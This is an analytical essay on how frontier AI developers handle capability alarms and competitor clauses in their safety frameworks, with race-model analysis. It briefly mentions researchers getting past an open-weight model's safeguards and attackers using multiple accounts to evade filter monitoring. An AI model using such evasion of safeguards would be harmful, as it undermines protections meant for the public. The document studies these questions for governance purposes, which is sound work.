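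An average like that doesn't show which users get refused. A virologist might set off a filter for biological weapons every day, while someone writing an essay or debugging a website hardly ever would. Constantin reports that rivals use the strictness of Anthropic's biological filters as a selling point, which suggests that the loss is concentrated among a small group with good reason to switch. Losing them would barely change Anthropic's market share, but it could matter more to the public, because the researchers most likely to leave are the ones whose work a model might speed up.

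Nobody has established whether Opus 4 needed the protections. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues could not answer the question, and Anthropic has not claimed that later evidence proved the designation right.

Anthropic's rivals soon began to plan or take similar precautions. In June 2025, a month after the launch, OpenAI described plans for stronger safeguards as its models approached its High threshold for biology. The other companies that made precautionary designations that year may have been following Anthropic's example, or they may have got similar test results at about the same time. Either way, if the leading companies all adopt a precaution within a few months, none of them is at much of a disadvantage to the others.

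### Older cases

Developers held models back before safety frameworks existed. OpenAI announced the text generator GPT-2 in February 2019 but withheld the full version, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce misleading text. It released larger versions in stages and the full one in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Outsiders had built a similar model by then. Of all these cases, this one looks the most like a false alarm, and the delay did OpenAI little harm because it had no product whose customers could leave. Google announced the chatbots Meena in 2020 and LaMDA in 2021 but made neither a general product, partly out of concern about safety and accuracy. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google released its answer, Bard, in March 2023. Anthropic had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but held it back until March 2023, partly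 to avoid speeding up a race between developers, which ChatGPT then started anyway. Google's delay is the best example of one that hurt the developer, because it lasted years and let a rival be first with something people badly wanted. That fits OpenRouter and a16z's finding about which developers keep their users. But caution was only one of Google's reasons, since it also had a search business to protect, and by October 2026 its models were level with OpenAI's again.

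### How much can anyone conclude?

None of the four recent cases is a proven false alarm. Two alarms were right, one is unresolved, and the September pause followed a real incident. So there is still almost no real-world evidence on whether false alarms move users to careless companies. The cases give some idea of what a company loses by delaying, whether or not the alarm was right, because a customer who leaves in August doesn't know how the tests will turn out in September.

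Four cases are far too few to detect a small loss. Suppose a developer's monthly user growth usually varies by about 2 percentage points around its trend, and a delay lowers growth by half a point that month. A researcher would need data on about 125 such delays to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If each delay instead lowered growth by 5 points, one or two would be enough. So the lack of any visible collapse after Astra or Mythos is evidence against very large losses, but it provides almost no evidence about losses of half a percent, which could add up over repeated delays.

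There is also no comparison group for measuring what OpenAI lost through the delay, which would require an otherwise identical company that released Astra in August. Anthropic didn't stop its releases that month, but it had different products, customers and safety problems. OpenAI's pauses also came in the same weeks as the news of the Hugging Face break-in. A business that left OpenAI in August may have left because of the break-in, and sales figures wouldn't show whether the break-in or the delay was the reason.

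Demand was growing so fast in 2026 that it could hide a loss of customers. A company that has to turn away subscribers looks healthy even if thousands of others have gone to a competitor. The year is therefore a poor guide to a slower market, where a developer would have to win lost customers back from rivals instead of replacing them with first-time users.

The developers in these cases also chose when to wait, and they may have done so mainly when waiting would do them little competitive harm. Anthropic restricted Mythos when it believed it was months ahead, and OpenAI had a model that customers would wait for. A developer that was already behind might have lost far more from the same four weeks, or might have released its model anyway. If it had quietly dismissed an uncertain test result and released on time, the public would probably never have heard about the result.

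## Which safety frameworks tie safeguards to what rivals do?

A developer might lower a model's safeguards because new evidence shows that the capability test's warning was false (re-evaluation), or because a rival has released a comparable model without similar protections, even though the developer still believes the warning (relaxation).

In the decision model, re-evaluation lowers *q*, the probability that the AI model is over the threshold, based on the developer's tests of that model. Relaxation relies on a higher *r*, the share of the harm that rivals would cause anyway, which the developer supports with facts about a rival's model. If that rival later adds strong filters, the case for relaxation weakens, but the case for re-evaluation stays the same.

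Developers can re-evaluate a model without special permission. When Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, it said it might remove or adjust them if further testing showed that the model had not crossed the threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements, explains that a high score on some tests doesn't establish that a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI can therefore ask for more evidence and conclude that a model is below the threshold, whatever its rivals are doing.

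Competitor clauses make a developer's safeguards depend on what rivals do, but they do not help correct a false alarm. Some let the developer relax its safeguards, and others commit it to delay or to match a rival's protections.

Developers can also change the threshold or the safeguards it requires. In October 2024 Anthropic decided that a model's early ability to copy itself and survive without human help would prompt more testing instead of automatically requiring stronger safeguards. On 14 May 2025, eight days before launching Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that the standard no longer required stopping sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic argued that few employees could do this, and that the main weapons risk came from large numbers of users getting past the filters. It did not cite competitors as a reason for either change.

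### OpenAI's conditions for lowering safeguards

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* contains a clause on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what other available models already pose. The clause applies if another developer builds or releases a model at the High or Critical level without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI may then lower the safeguards it requires in the same area, so a rival's poorly protected biology model could not justify weaker protections against hacking. It must meet all of these conditions:

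- rigorously confirm that the rival has done this;
- judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- publicly acknowledge the change;
- keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's;
- share information to support that claim.

How easily OpenAI could confirm that the clause's trigger has been met depends on the rival's model. OpenAI can download an open-weight model and test its abilities and protections. With a closed model, it can buy access and try to get past the filters, but it can't see the monitoring behind them. The clause also covers models that a rival has developed but not released, which an outsider could rarely test.

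The condition about overall risk is separate from the comparison with the rival. Suppose a rival's model blocks 40% of dangerous requests in a test and OpenAI's blocks 95%. If OpenAI let its figure fall to 60%, it would still be more protective than the rival, but it would break the condition on overall risk if the change gave many more attackers useful help. To meet that condition in the decision model, OpenAI would need a replacement share close to 1, meaning that almost all the harm would happen anyway.

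The clause has no time limit and no rule for restoring the safeguards if the rival improves its own. It also doesn't specify how much information OpenAI must share. OpenAI could let outsiders check the comparison by publishing the results of the same attacks on both models, but it could try to meet the condition by sharing much less.

OpenAI's chief executive or a delegate decides whether to relax safeguards, under the company's ordinary process. The company's leadership appoints the Safety Advisory Group's members and can act without the group's advice, though the board can reverse the decision. The same process governs changes to the framework, so the leadership could also rewrite the conditions for relaxing safeguards, subject to the board.

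Rivals can influence OpenAI's decisions even when OpenAI does not invoke the clause. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", which comes from rivals' models that have crossed the same thresholds. The framework does not apply the clause's conditions to this review. If the group accepted weaker filters partly because similar models were already available, OpenAI might treat this as an ordinary decision that the safeguards were sufficient and announce no adjustment. OpenAI might still reveal the reasoning, because it must explain its deployment decisions publicly.

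### Has OpenAI's 2026 rewrite changed the clause?

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it would revise the *Preparedness Framework*, after the Hugging Face break-in and the early finding about Astra. It wanted the framework to cover safeguards during training as well as at release, but said nothing about the competitor clause. Jakob Pachocki, its chief scientist, told reporters that the company also wanted to prepare for similar developments outside OpenAI, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*.

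OpenAI was still revising its framework when it launched Astra. On 1 September it judged the model against the existing framework's Critical threshold, and on 28 September it was still working on a framework for its new training practices. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes protections for research, internal use and public release. None of these announcements includes a new competitor clause, so the April 2025 wording appears to be OpenAI's latest published version.

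The delay in revising the framework matters for the Critical level because the April 2025 version did not specify the safeguards a Critical model would need. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level, and the framework required it to halt further development until it had specified those safeguards. OpenAI did introduce much stricter protections for Astra, but the 2025 text has no Critical standard against which outsiders could measure a later relaxation.

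### Anthropic's escape clauses before 2026

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, said the company could loosen its restrictions substantially in an extreme emergency. This meant that a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely and imminent, and that AI would help in the defence. An ordinary competitor with poor filters would not have met that test. Anthropic would loosen the restrictions only in consultation with governments, and would make its case publicly as far as possible.

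The October 2024 version had a much broader exception. Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer had crossed or was about to cross a capability threshold without equivalent protections, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that it would then add little to the total risk. It promised that if it lowered its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

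Anthropic's clause came six months before OpenAI's and put looser limits on weakening safeguards. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic did not promise to stay more protective than the rival or to share evidence that it had. It did promise to press for regulation, which OpenAI did not. Both clauses let the company keep a strict general rule but make an exception if a rival ignored the danger.

Anthropic's February 2026 revision dropped the general promise on risk and separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry, so Anthropic no longer needed the exception.

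Some of Anthropic's plans still don't depend on rivals. For models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, the company promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. This promise would still apply if a competitor used weaker filters. Anthropic can change the policy, but it must publish the new version by the date it takes effect and record what changed.

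### When Anthropic promises to delay or match

An appendix to version 3.4 of the policy, in effect since 8 July 2026, sets out what Anthropic will do in three competitive situations. Two of them apply only to a "highly capable" model, which the policy defines as one that either can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost or contributes to a dramatic acceleration in AI progress.

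Anthropic defines that acceleration as a doubling of the rate of progress, plausibly caused in part by AI research tools. For example, if AI developers would normally increase effective computing power ninefold in a year, they would have to increase it 81-fold, which is two years' progress in one. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that steady progress would not count, even if it would have been much slower without AI.

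A model that can help make a biological weapon or break into secure systems is therefore not automatically "highly capable". Anthropic restricted its Mythos models because of their hacking abilities, but the policy has no separate threshold for hacking, so the appendix would not have required the restriction unless the models also met the research threshold. Most of the false alarms that developers worry about today would not trigger the appendix's promises to delay either.

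#### Anthropic in the lead

The first commitment applies if Anthropic has developed, or is about to develop, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will do so soon. Anthropic will then delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

The commitment ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Suppose it needs a year to build the safeguards but a rival catches up after seven months. Anthropic could still choose to wait the remaining five months to finish them, but the commitment would no longer require it to.

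#### Competitors with strong safety measures

The second commitment applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has or is developing a highly capable model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic will then meet or exceed those competitors' overall level of risk reduction, and will delay as needed until it does.

This commitment is hard to trigger because it requires strong evidence about every competitor close to such a model. Suppose there are four, all of them careful, and Anthropic has an independent 80% chance of obtaining that evidence about each. It would obtain evidence about all four only 41% of the time. Companies could improve those odds by publishing more about their safeguards, and Anthropic says it hopes they will.

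Neither commitment applies when a competitor with weak safeguards is close behind, because Anthropic then lacks a secure lead and its competitors are not all careful. The competitive argument against delay is strongest in this case, and Anthropic has left itself free to decide whether to delay.

#### A competitor with a better safeguard

The third commitment, to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard, can apply to any model. For example, OpenAI's closer monitoring of training could qualify if Anthropic had strong evidence that it reduced risk much more than Anthropic's own monitoring. But Anthropic does not promise to delay a model while it catches up.

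All three commitments specify when Anthropic should be more careful, and none allows it to remove a safeguard because a rival lacks one. In cases the appendix doesn't cover, the policy says only that Anthropic would "strongly consider pausing". The Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member responsible for the policy, makes the judgment calls on how to apply it.

### Going ahead because rivals pose the same risk

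Anthropic's policy separately covers decisions to continue despite high risk. The company publishes Risk Reports every three to six months that assess its models and explain whether their benefits justify their dangers. In these reports, Anthropic must acknowledge a significant risk even when it thinks its own models add little to the risk others already pose.

Extra requirements apply if Anthropic finds that the industry-wide risk from systems such as its own is high and justifies continuing partly on the basis of marginal risk. The report must then cover four more subjects:

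- how Anthropic's abilities and safeguards compare with those of relevant competitors;
- how that comparison affected its assessment;
- what benefits come from keeping its models available or developing stronger ones;
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

This keeps some of the 2024 clause's conditions, because Anthropic must still acknowledge the danger and explain its efforts to get governments to act. But unlike OpenAI, Anthropic has no rule that its safeguards must remain stronger than the careless rival's.

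At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve a Risk Report and then notify the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to continue, both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the report, so the trust can block it.

However, the policy has no measure of what counts as a "major" role. A report that gave marginal risk as one of several reasons would need the extra analysis but might not need the extra approval. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have some room to decide whether marginal risk played a major role, though the trust would see the report either way.

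The board approves changes to the policy after consulting the trust, but doesn't need its consent. If the trust refused to approve a report that relied on marginal risk, the board could in principle remove the rule requiring the trust's approval, though it would have to do so publicly.

Relying on marginal risk does not by itself require Anthropic to get an external review. The company must get one only when a report covers a highly capable model and omits information that readers would need to judge its conclusions. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to request a review of any report. Reviewers have 30 days to comment, but the board and trust do not yet have to wait for them to finish before deciding.

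### How the main terms compare

In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind recommended protections for the industry as a whole and said its own adoption of them might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. This condition is broader than OpenAI's clause because it doesn't require a particular rival to have released a dangerous model.

| Framework | Trigger | Conditions or commitment | Who decides | What it publishes |
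|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival has a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | May relax if it confirms this, overall risk does not meaningfully rise and its safeguards stay stronger | Chief executive or delegate; the board can reverse | The change and information supporting the comparison |
| Anthropic, September 2023 | A bad actor's recklessness makes global catastrophe likely and imminent | May relax in consultation with governments | Anthropic | Its case, as far as possible |
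| Anthropic, October 2024 | A rival crosses, or is about to cross, a threshold without equivalent safeguards | May relax while urging the US government to regulate | Anthropic | An acknowledgement of overall risk |
| Anthropic, July 2026: lead | It alone has, or will soon have, a highly capable model | Delays until it can show that risk is contained or its lead ends | Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy | No separate notice required |
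| Anthropic, July 2026: careful rivals | All rivals with such models have strong safety arguments | Matches their risk reduction and delays if necessary | Same officer | No separate notice required |
| Anthropic, July 2026: better safeguard | A rival has a much better protection at comparable or lower cost | Makes a significant effort to match it, without promising to delay | Same officer | No separate notice required |
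| Anthropic, July 2026: marginal risk | Industry-wide risk is high, and rivals' risk helps justify continuing | Adds four analyses to its Risk Report | Board and trust must approve if the role is major | Risk Report, possibly with redactions |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other organisations don't adopt similar protections | Adoption of its own protections may depend on theirs | Google DeepMind | No separate notice specified |

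### Comparisons hidden in the thresholds

A framework can tie safeguards to what rivals do even if it has no clause about competitors. Developers often judge how dangerous a model is by how much it adds to what people could do without it. If they compare it with whatever is available today, a rival's release can make their next model seem less dangerous, even though its abilities haven't changed.

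OpenAI and Anthropic tie some of their biological thresholds to a fixed date, so releasing another model in 2026 can't move the baseline. OpenAI asks how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools of 2021. For new chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

Other developers used a moving comparison in their 2025 frameworks:

| Developer | What it compared the model with | Can a rival's release change the comparison? |
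|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biological threshold | Tools available in 2021 | No |
| Anthropic, new chemical and biological weapons | The best AI models of 2023 | No |
| Microsoft | Currently available tools and information, including open-weight models | Yes |
| Amazon, weapons threshold | Other publicly available research and tools | Yes |
| Meta, critical threshold | Whether the model "uniquely" enables a catastrophic attack | Yes |

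Suppose a Meta model is the first that would enable a particular biological attack, so it meets Meta's critical threshold. If a competitor releases an equally capable model the next day, Meta's model is no longer the only one that enables the attack. Under a literal reading of Meta's wording, the threshold then no longer applies, even though Meta has learned nothing new about its model and has not improved its safeguards. Meta could still decide that the model was too dangerous to release.

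Such a comparison can be reasonable if the same attackers can use the rival's product. But it makes a decision to relax safeguards look like a capability finding. OpenAI's competitor clause at least requires the company to tell the public that it is lowering its safeguards because of a rival.

xAI used a different kind of test in August 2025. One of its release criteria was that a model should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted requests. A rival's release has no effect on that percentage, though xAI can still revise the limit or the list of requests.

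These terms may change quickly. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares 12 developers' frameworks, including those of all seven companies discussed here, and finds that every framework has a policy for updating it. Any developer can therefore add a competitor clause or remove one it already has.

### Do the law and the EU code limit relaxation?

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. The law doesn't set a minimum level of safeguards, so a developer could include a clause tying its safeguards to what rivals do and still comply.

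The law limits one marginal risk argument. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes dangers from information that people can already find in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the kind of general model behind chatbots. A company can therefore cite a public textbook to claim this exclusion, but not a competitor's chatbot that gives the same answer.

OpenAI's competitor clause is in its *Preparedness Framework*, not in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, the document that SB 53 requires. The latter requires OpenAI to hold back a model if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, and it makes no exception for a rival with weaker safeguards. OpenAI could therefore meet every condition of the competitor clause and still violate the *Frontier Governance Framework* if relaxing its safeguards left too much risk.

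The legal document also covers smaller disasters than the *Preparedness Framework* does. It includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the *Preparedness Framework* concerns thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Relaxing safeguards might therefore seem minor under the framework's definition but matter under the legal document's.

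Anthropic likewise handles SB 53 in a separate compliance framework. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* remains voluntary, so the law's requirement to follow a published framework doesn't necessarily make the three commitments in the appendix enforceable. Those commitments could carry more legal weight if Anthropic also included them in the compliance framework.

Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to go ahead with a model only if they have found its systemic risks acceptable. They also agree to send updates of their frameworks to the EU's AI Office within five business days. Signatories must judge the risks of their own model, so a careless competitor isn't enough to justify a release. But they write their own criteria for acceptable risk, and they might try to take rivals' models into account. The AI Office could challenge that reasoning.

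The code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it in 2025, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta declined to sign. The EU AI Act still requires Meta to assess and reduce systemic risks, but the company can choose another way to show that it has done so.

### Has any developer used these terms?

No developer is publicly known to have lowered a model's safeguards under a competitor clause. For OpenAI, this is some evidence that it hasn't done so, because its rules require it to acknowledge such a change publicly. It is weaker evidence about OpenAI's ordinary safeguard reviews, where the company can consider rivals' models without announcing an adjustment.

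The clearest recent test of the clause came in September 2026, when OpenAI launched Astra while competitors were selling models of similar general ability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* reports that the company significantly strengthened the protections against harmful hacking rather than weakening them. However, the best-known competing models also had safeguards, so OpenAI may have had no grounds for using the clause.

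OpenAI would have a better case for invoking the clause over GLM-5.3, the open-weight model whose safeguards Anthropic's researchers easily got past. Confirming that GLM-5.3 met the High threshold for cybersecurity would probably satisfy the trigger. OpenAI would still have to show that weaker protections on its own models would not meaningfully add to the danger. That would be difficult for Astra, which OpenAI had rated Critical, because a High model can't do everything a Critical one can.

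If Anthropic relied on marginal risk, this would appear in its Risk Reports, the first of which came out in February 2026. Anthropic would have to conclude in the report that industry-wide risk was high and include the four extra analyses. A comparison between Claude and a competitor's model would not be enough to show that Anthropic had relied on marginal risk, since a developer can make that comparison without using it to justify going ahead.

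Anthropic's plans suggest that it would first need the argument about rivals for new kinds of biological weapons and for models that automate AI research. In these two areas, the strict recommendations it makes for the whole industry call for much stronger security, which Anthropic may not be able to provide in time. It expects to keep meeting its recommendations for known chemical and biological weapons and for the risk that its models might sabotage people's work, but it makes no such prediction for the other two areas.

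The record includes one large change that a developer made because of competition, Anthropic's February 2026 revision. Anthropic rewrote the policy in advance rather than announcing that a particular rival had triggered the 2024 escape clause. The rewrite didn't require Anthropic to prove that any competitor had crossed a threshold with weak safeguards.

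## Do competitor clauses limit risk or lower everyone's standards?

A competitor clause can lower standards across the industry if a developer only has to stay safer than its weakest rival, but it can limit risk if the developer must also keep the total danger from rising. OpenAI's clause sets both conditions, and the one about total danger is harder to check. The pressure behind such clauses is clearest in race models, where a team can move faster by taking fewer precautions.

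### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster for everyone. The other teams' safety levels don't affect the outcome, because those teams never finish.

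A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds, the team's payoff is 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.2 and 0.9, both know this, and e is 1. The weaker team gains nothing if the stronger team wins safely, so it drops all its precautions and scores 0.9. The stronger team can choose a safety level of just under 0.3 and still win, so the chance of disaster is about 70%. If e is 0.5, the stronger team can choose a safety level of 0.6. Losing is then worth 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 to the weaker team, so it has no reason to win with a safety level below 0.3. The chance of disaster falls to 40%. In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by e, up to a maximum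 of 1.

The table applies the paper's formulas to teams whose capabilities are random, with µ at 1.5. It gives the chance of disaster.

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

Lower enmity always reduces the risk, and extra teams usually increase it. Extra teams reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case only weak teams skimp on safety, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two. With µ at 10 and e at 1, the risk is 1.3% for two teams and 0.5% for five.

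The surprising result is that the race is safest when teams don't know where they stand, because they can't tell whether cutting corners would let them win. When all capabilities are public, two closely matched teams know that slightly lowering their safety standards could decide the race.

The model assumes that the danger is real, but it can be changed to allow for a false alarm. With two teams, e at 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, each team in the original model chooses a safety level of 0.75. If there is only an 80% chance that skimping on precautions is dangerous, each team cuts its safety level to 0.5, and the chance of disaster rises from 25% to 40%. If that chance is one third, as it was after a single alarm in the earlier decision model, both teams drop their precautions completely and the chance of disaster is 33%. Doubt about an alarm can therefore make a race more dangerous,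 because competitors respond by taking more risks.

### What later models add

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, using a "decisiveness" parameter for how reliably better performance wins. A team that scores 0.3 higher than its rival wins 57% of the time when decisiveness is 1 and 95% when it is 10.

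More decisive races are more dangerous under most conditions, because a small sacrifice of safety is more likely to win the race. Decisiveness also changes the result about information, because when luck matters, making capabilities public is safer than leaving each team to know only its own. In the paper's main example, publicity is more dangerous only when decisiveness is above about 6, the level at which a lead of 0.3 wins 86% of the time.

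The paper is about states building military technology, but the same reasoning can apply to companies. Competition between AI companies is probably not very decisive. Lawfare argues that this competition has no end point, that rivals quickly copy what the leader learns, and that AI products have few of the network effects that would let the first company keep its market. If so, openness about capabilities is more likely to help than it is in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

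AI companies also differ from the teams in the basic model because the losers ship products too. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a race becomes more dangerous when the loser's safety counts as well as the winner's. Part of the benefit of a team's caution then arrives when its rival wins, which the team values much less. In the version where nobody knows any capabilities, with enmity at 0.9, teams choose a safety level 45% lower when both teams' safety counts equally than when only the winner's does. (This assumes that they would not choose complete safety in either case.)

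Better safety technology doesn't always reduce risk. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* presents a model by Trager and four co-authors in which companies respond to a safety breakthrough by building riskier, more capable systems, and competition can cancel the whole benefit. The exception is a company that already gets as much performance as it can, because it has little room to trade extra safety for more performance. Small safety improvements may therefore help most at the least careful companies.

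Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that when the same resources are divided among more firms, more goes to speed and less to safety. In large enough markets, firms race even though they expect success to leave them worse off. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, instead assumes that each added laboratory has its own computers. In the main version of the model, laboratories put 11% of their computing into making AI more capable when there are two of them, 50% when there are three, and 95%, the most the model allows, when there are four or five. Each laboratory gets the full commercial benefit of its speed but counts only its own share of the danger.

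### When does one developer's caution help?

In the two-team example with e at 1, suppose the stronger team raises its safety level from 0.3 to 0.5 on its own. Its score falls to 0.7, and the weaker team can now win with a safety level just under 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 70% to about 80%. If the stronger team's lead were 0.6 instead of 0.3, it could choose 0.5 and still win, so caution helps in this model as long as the more cautious team's lead is large enough for it to win anyway.

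Anthropic's promise to delay a "highly capable" model while it has a significant lead fits this result. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) also finds that a competitor that is behind often won't use a risky technology until it catches up, if it is not very capable or the rivals are only moderately hostile. A leader facing such a competitor can wait without provoking a reckless release.

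In Gan's model, caution by one of several equal competitors also helps, because every laboratory adds to the danger whether or not it wins. Three laboratories each start with half their computing devoted to capabilities research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%, a figure Gan takes from a scenario rather than an estimate based on evidence. If one laboratory almost stops this research, the others reduce its share of their computing from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. If all three follow the same limit, it falls to 6%.

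One of three laboratories acting alone achieves 27% of the benefit of all three acting, which is close to its proportional share. Gan emphasises how much less one laboratory achieves alone, but the figure is hard to reconcile with the claim that unilateral caution achieves nothing. However, a company would have to give up almost all its capabilities research to get this result, which is far more than delaying a finished model by six weeks.

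When one laboratory holds back, its rivals may slow down or speed up. Their chances of winning improve, so they have more to lose in a catastrophe, but they can also gain more from extra speed. Gan finds that in a three-way race, a small amount of restraint makes rivals slow down if the commercial prize is worth more than three times what each laboratory keeps without winning it, and speed up if the prize is worth less. With five laboratories the threshold is 15 times, so the same restraint is more likely to make rivals speed up in a crowded market.

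A firm's choice to race or hold back can also depend on what it expects its competitor to do. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. If the danger is low, both race. If it is high, holding back to let safety research catch up is stable and racing isn't. In between, either outcome can last, depending on these expectations. A visible delay might help lead firms to expect restraint from each other.

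A rival can't respond to caution it doesn't know about. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), if each firm can immediately see when the other stops, both stop before the danger gets too high. If news of a stop travels very slowly, racing forever can become self-sustaining. But faster detection can also tempt a firm to wait for proof that its rival has stopped before stopping itself.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players' choices depended on what their opponent did, and that players who fell behind took more risks. If companies behave like this, one developer weakening its safeguards could lead others to do the same. But the races were short, players risked only their own payoff, and the researchers found these patterns in analyses they had not planned in advance.

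### The case for writing an exception down

In all these models, a team decides again how safe to be when the pressure arrives, whatever it promised before. This is the best argument for a competitor clause. A strict rule protects nobody if the company would abandon it as soon as a rival shipped a dangerous AI model, while a clause at least specifies what the company must keep doing.

Suppose a strict rule requires a protection score of 95 out of 100, but under pressure a company would follow it only 20% of the time and otherwise fall to 40. Its average score would be 51. If a competitor clause let the score fall to 75, and the company followed that looser rule 90% of the time and otherwise fell to 40, the average would be 71.5. The strict rule does better only if the company would follow it more than 57% of the time.

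People who disagree about the clauses often disagree about that percentage. Williams and Freund doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused under its old policy. But Anthropic did restrict its Mythos models, and OpenAI delayed Astra while no rival waited, so developers sometimes hold back under real pressure. Both delays lasted only weeks or months, so they are weaker evidence of what a company would do if waiting took a year.

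Stated conditions also make it easier to notice when a company lowers its standards. A company without a clause can decide that its filters are "sufficient" and never mention its rivals. OpenAI's clause requires it to acknowledge the change publicly, which gives customers, regulators and employees a chance to object.

A competitor clause might deter a careless rival. Mowshowitz, who criticises much of OpenAI's framework, accepts that the clause can create good incentives. A company that drops its safeguards to win customers gains less if it expects competitors to follow. Fudenberg and Koh also find that the threat of a future race can encourage firms to hold back now. Deterrence is less likely to work on an open-weight developer that cares more about wide adoption than about leading OpenAI, or on a developer that doesn't believe its model is dangerous.

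### The weakest developer can set the floor

Suppose three developers have equally capable models, and their safeguards block 90%, 80% and 50% of dangerous requests. A rule that requires a developer to be "more protective than the rival" lets the first two weaken their safeguards to 51% and still truthfully say they are safer than the third.

If each developer receives 100 dangerous requests, the total number that get through rises from 80 to 148. For an attacker who can try all three models, the chance that at least one answers a given request rises from 64% to 87%, assuming that the filters fail independently. The weakest model hasn't changed, but the other two now let more dangerous requests through.

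The effect is much smaller if attackers already prefer the weakest model. Suppose it receives 900 of every 1,000 dangerous requests, and the other two models receive 50 each. The same relaxation then raises the number that get through from 465 to 499, or about 7%. The marginal risk argument is most convincing in this case, but it holds only while attackers keep using the same models. More of them might switch to the two better-known developers once they heard that those developers had weakened their filters.

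The minimum standard also depends on who counts as a rival. Anthropic's researchers easily got past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model. If a developer is compared with that model, it could remain "more protective" while blocking little more than a third of attempts to bypass its safeguards, or almost none, depending on the test.

OpenAI's condition on overall risk is meant to prevent this. In the earlier case, each developer receives 100 dangerous requests and 80 get through in total. If a "meaningful" increase meant anything above 5%, only 84 could get through after the change. The first developer could lower its score from 90% to 86%, but not to 51%. The condition on overall risk would then almost entirely determine how far the developer could lower its score, and the comparison with the rival would hardly matter.

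### Small increases add up

A limit on each relaxation can still allow a large increase in risk over time. Suppose a developer relaxes its safeguards ten times, and each change raises the risk by 4%, which reviewers consider minor. Because the increases compound, the risk rises by about 48% in total (1.04^10 ≈ 1.48). If three developers each did this and every change raised the same shared risk by 4%, that risk would more than triple.

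This can happen even if everyone acts honestly. Each reviewer compares the new risk with the risk just before the change, and each increase is small. A reviewer who compared every change with the original level would find that the second change raised the total increase above 8%. OpenAI's clause doesn't specify which comparison to use.

The increases could also outlast their cause. A developer might lower its safeguards because of a careless rival that later improves its own. Since the clause has no rule for restoring the old level, the developer could keep the weaker safeguards until the next careless release, then use them as the starting point for further reductions.

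### Can outsiders confirm a rival's safeguards?

OpenAI promises to "rigorously" confirm that a rival's protections are weak, but outsiders can't see the monitoring behind a closed model's filters, so those protections can look weaker than they are.

Suppose a rival's filter lets through 40% of dangerous requests, but the rival closes any account after its fifth blocked request. An attacker needs ten useful answers to carry out a plan. A tester who sends one request at a time would report that 40% succeed. An attacker with a single account would get all ten answers less than 2% of the time. Someone with many accounts would do better unless the rival also linked those accounts, and a tester would find it hard to discover whether it did.

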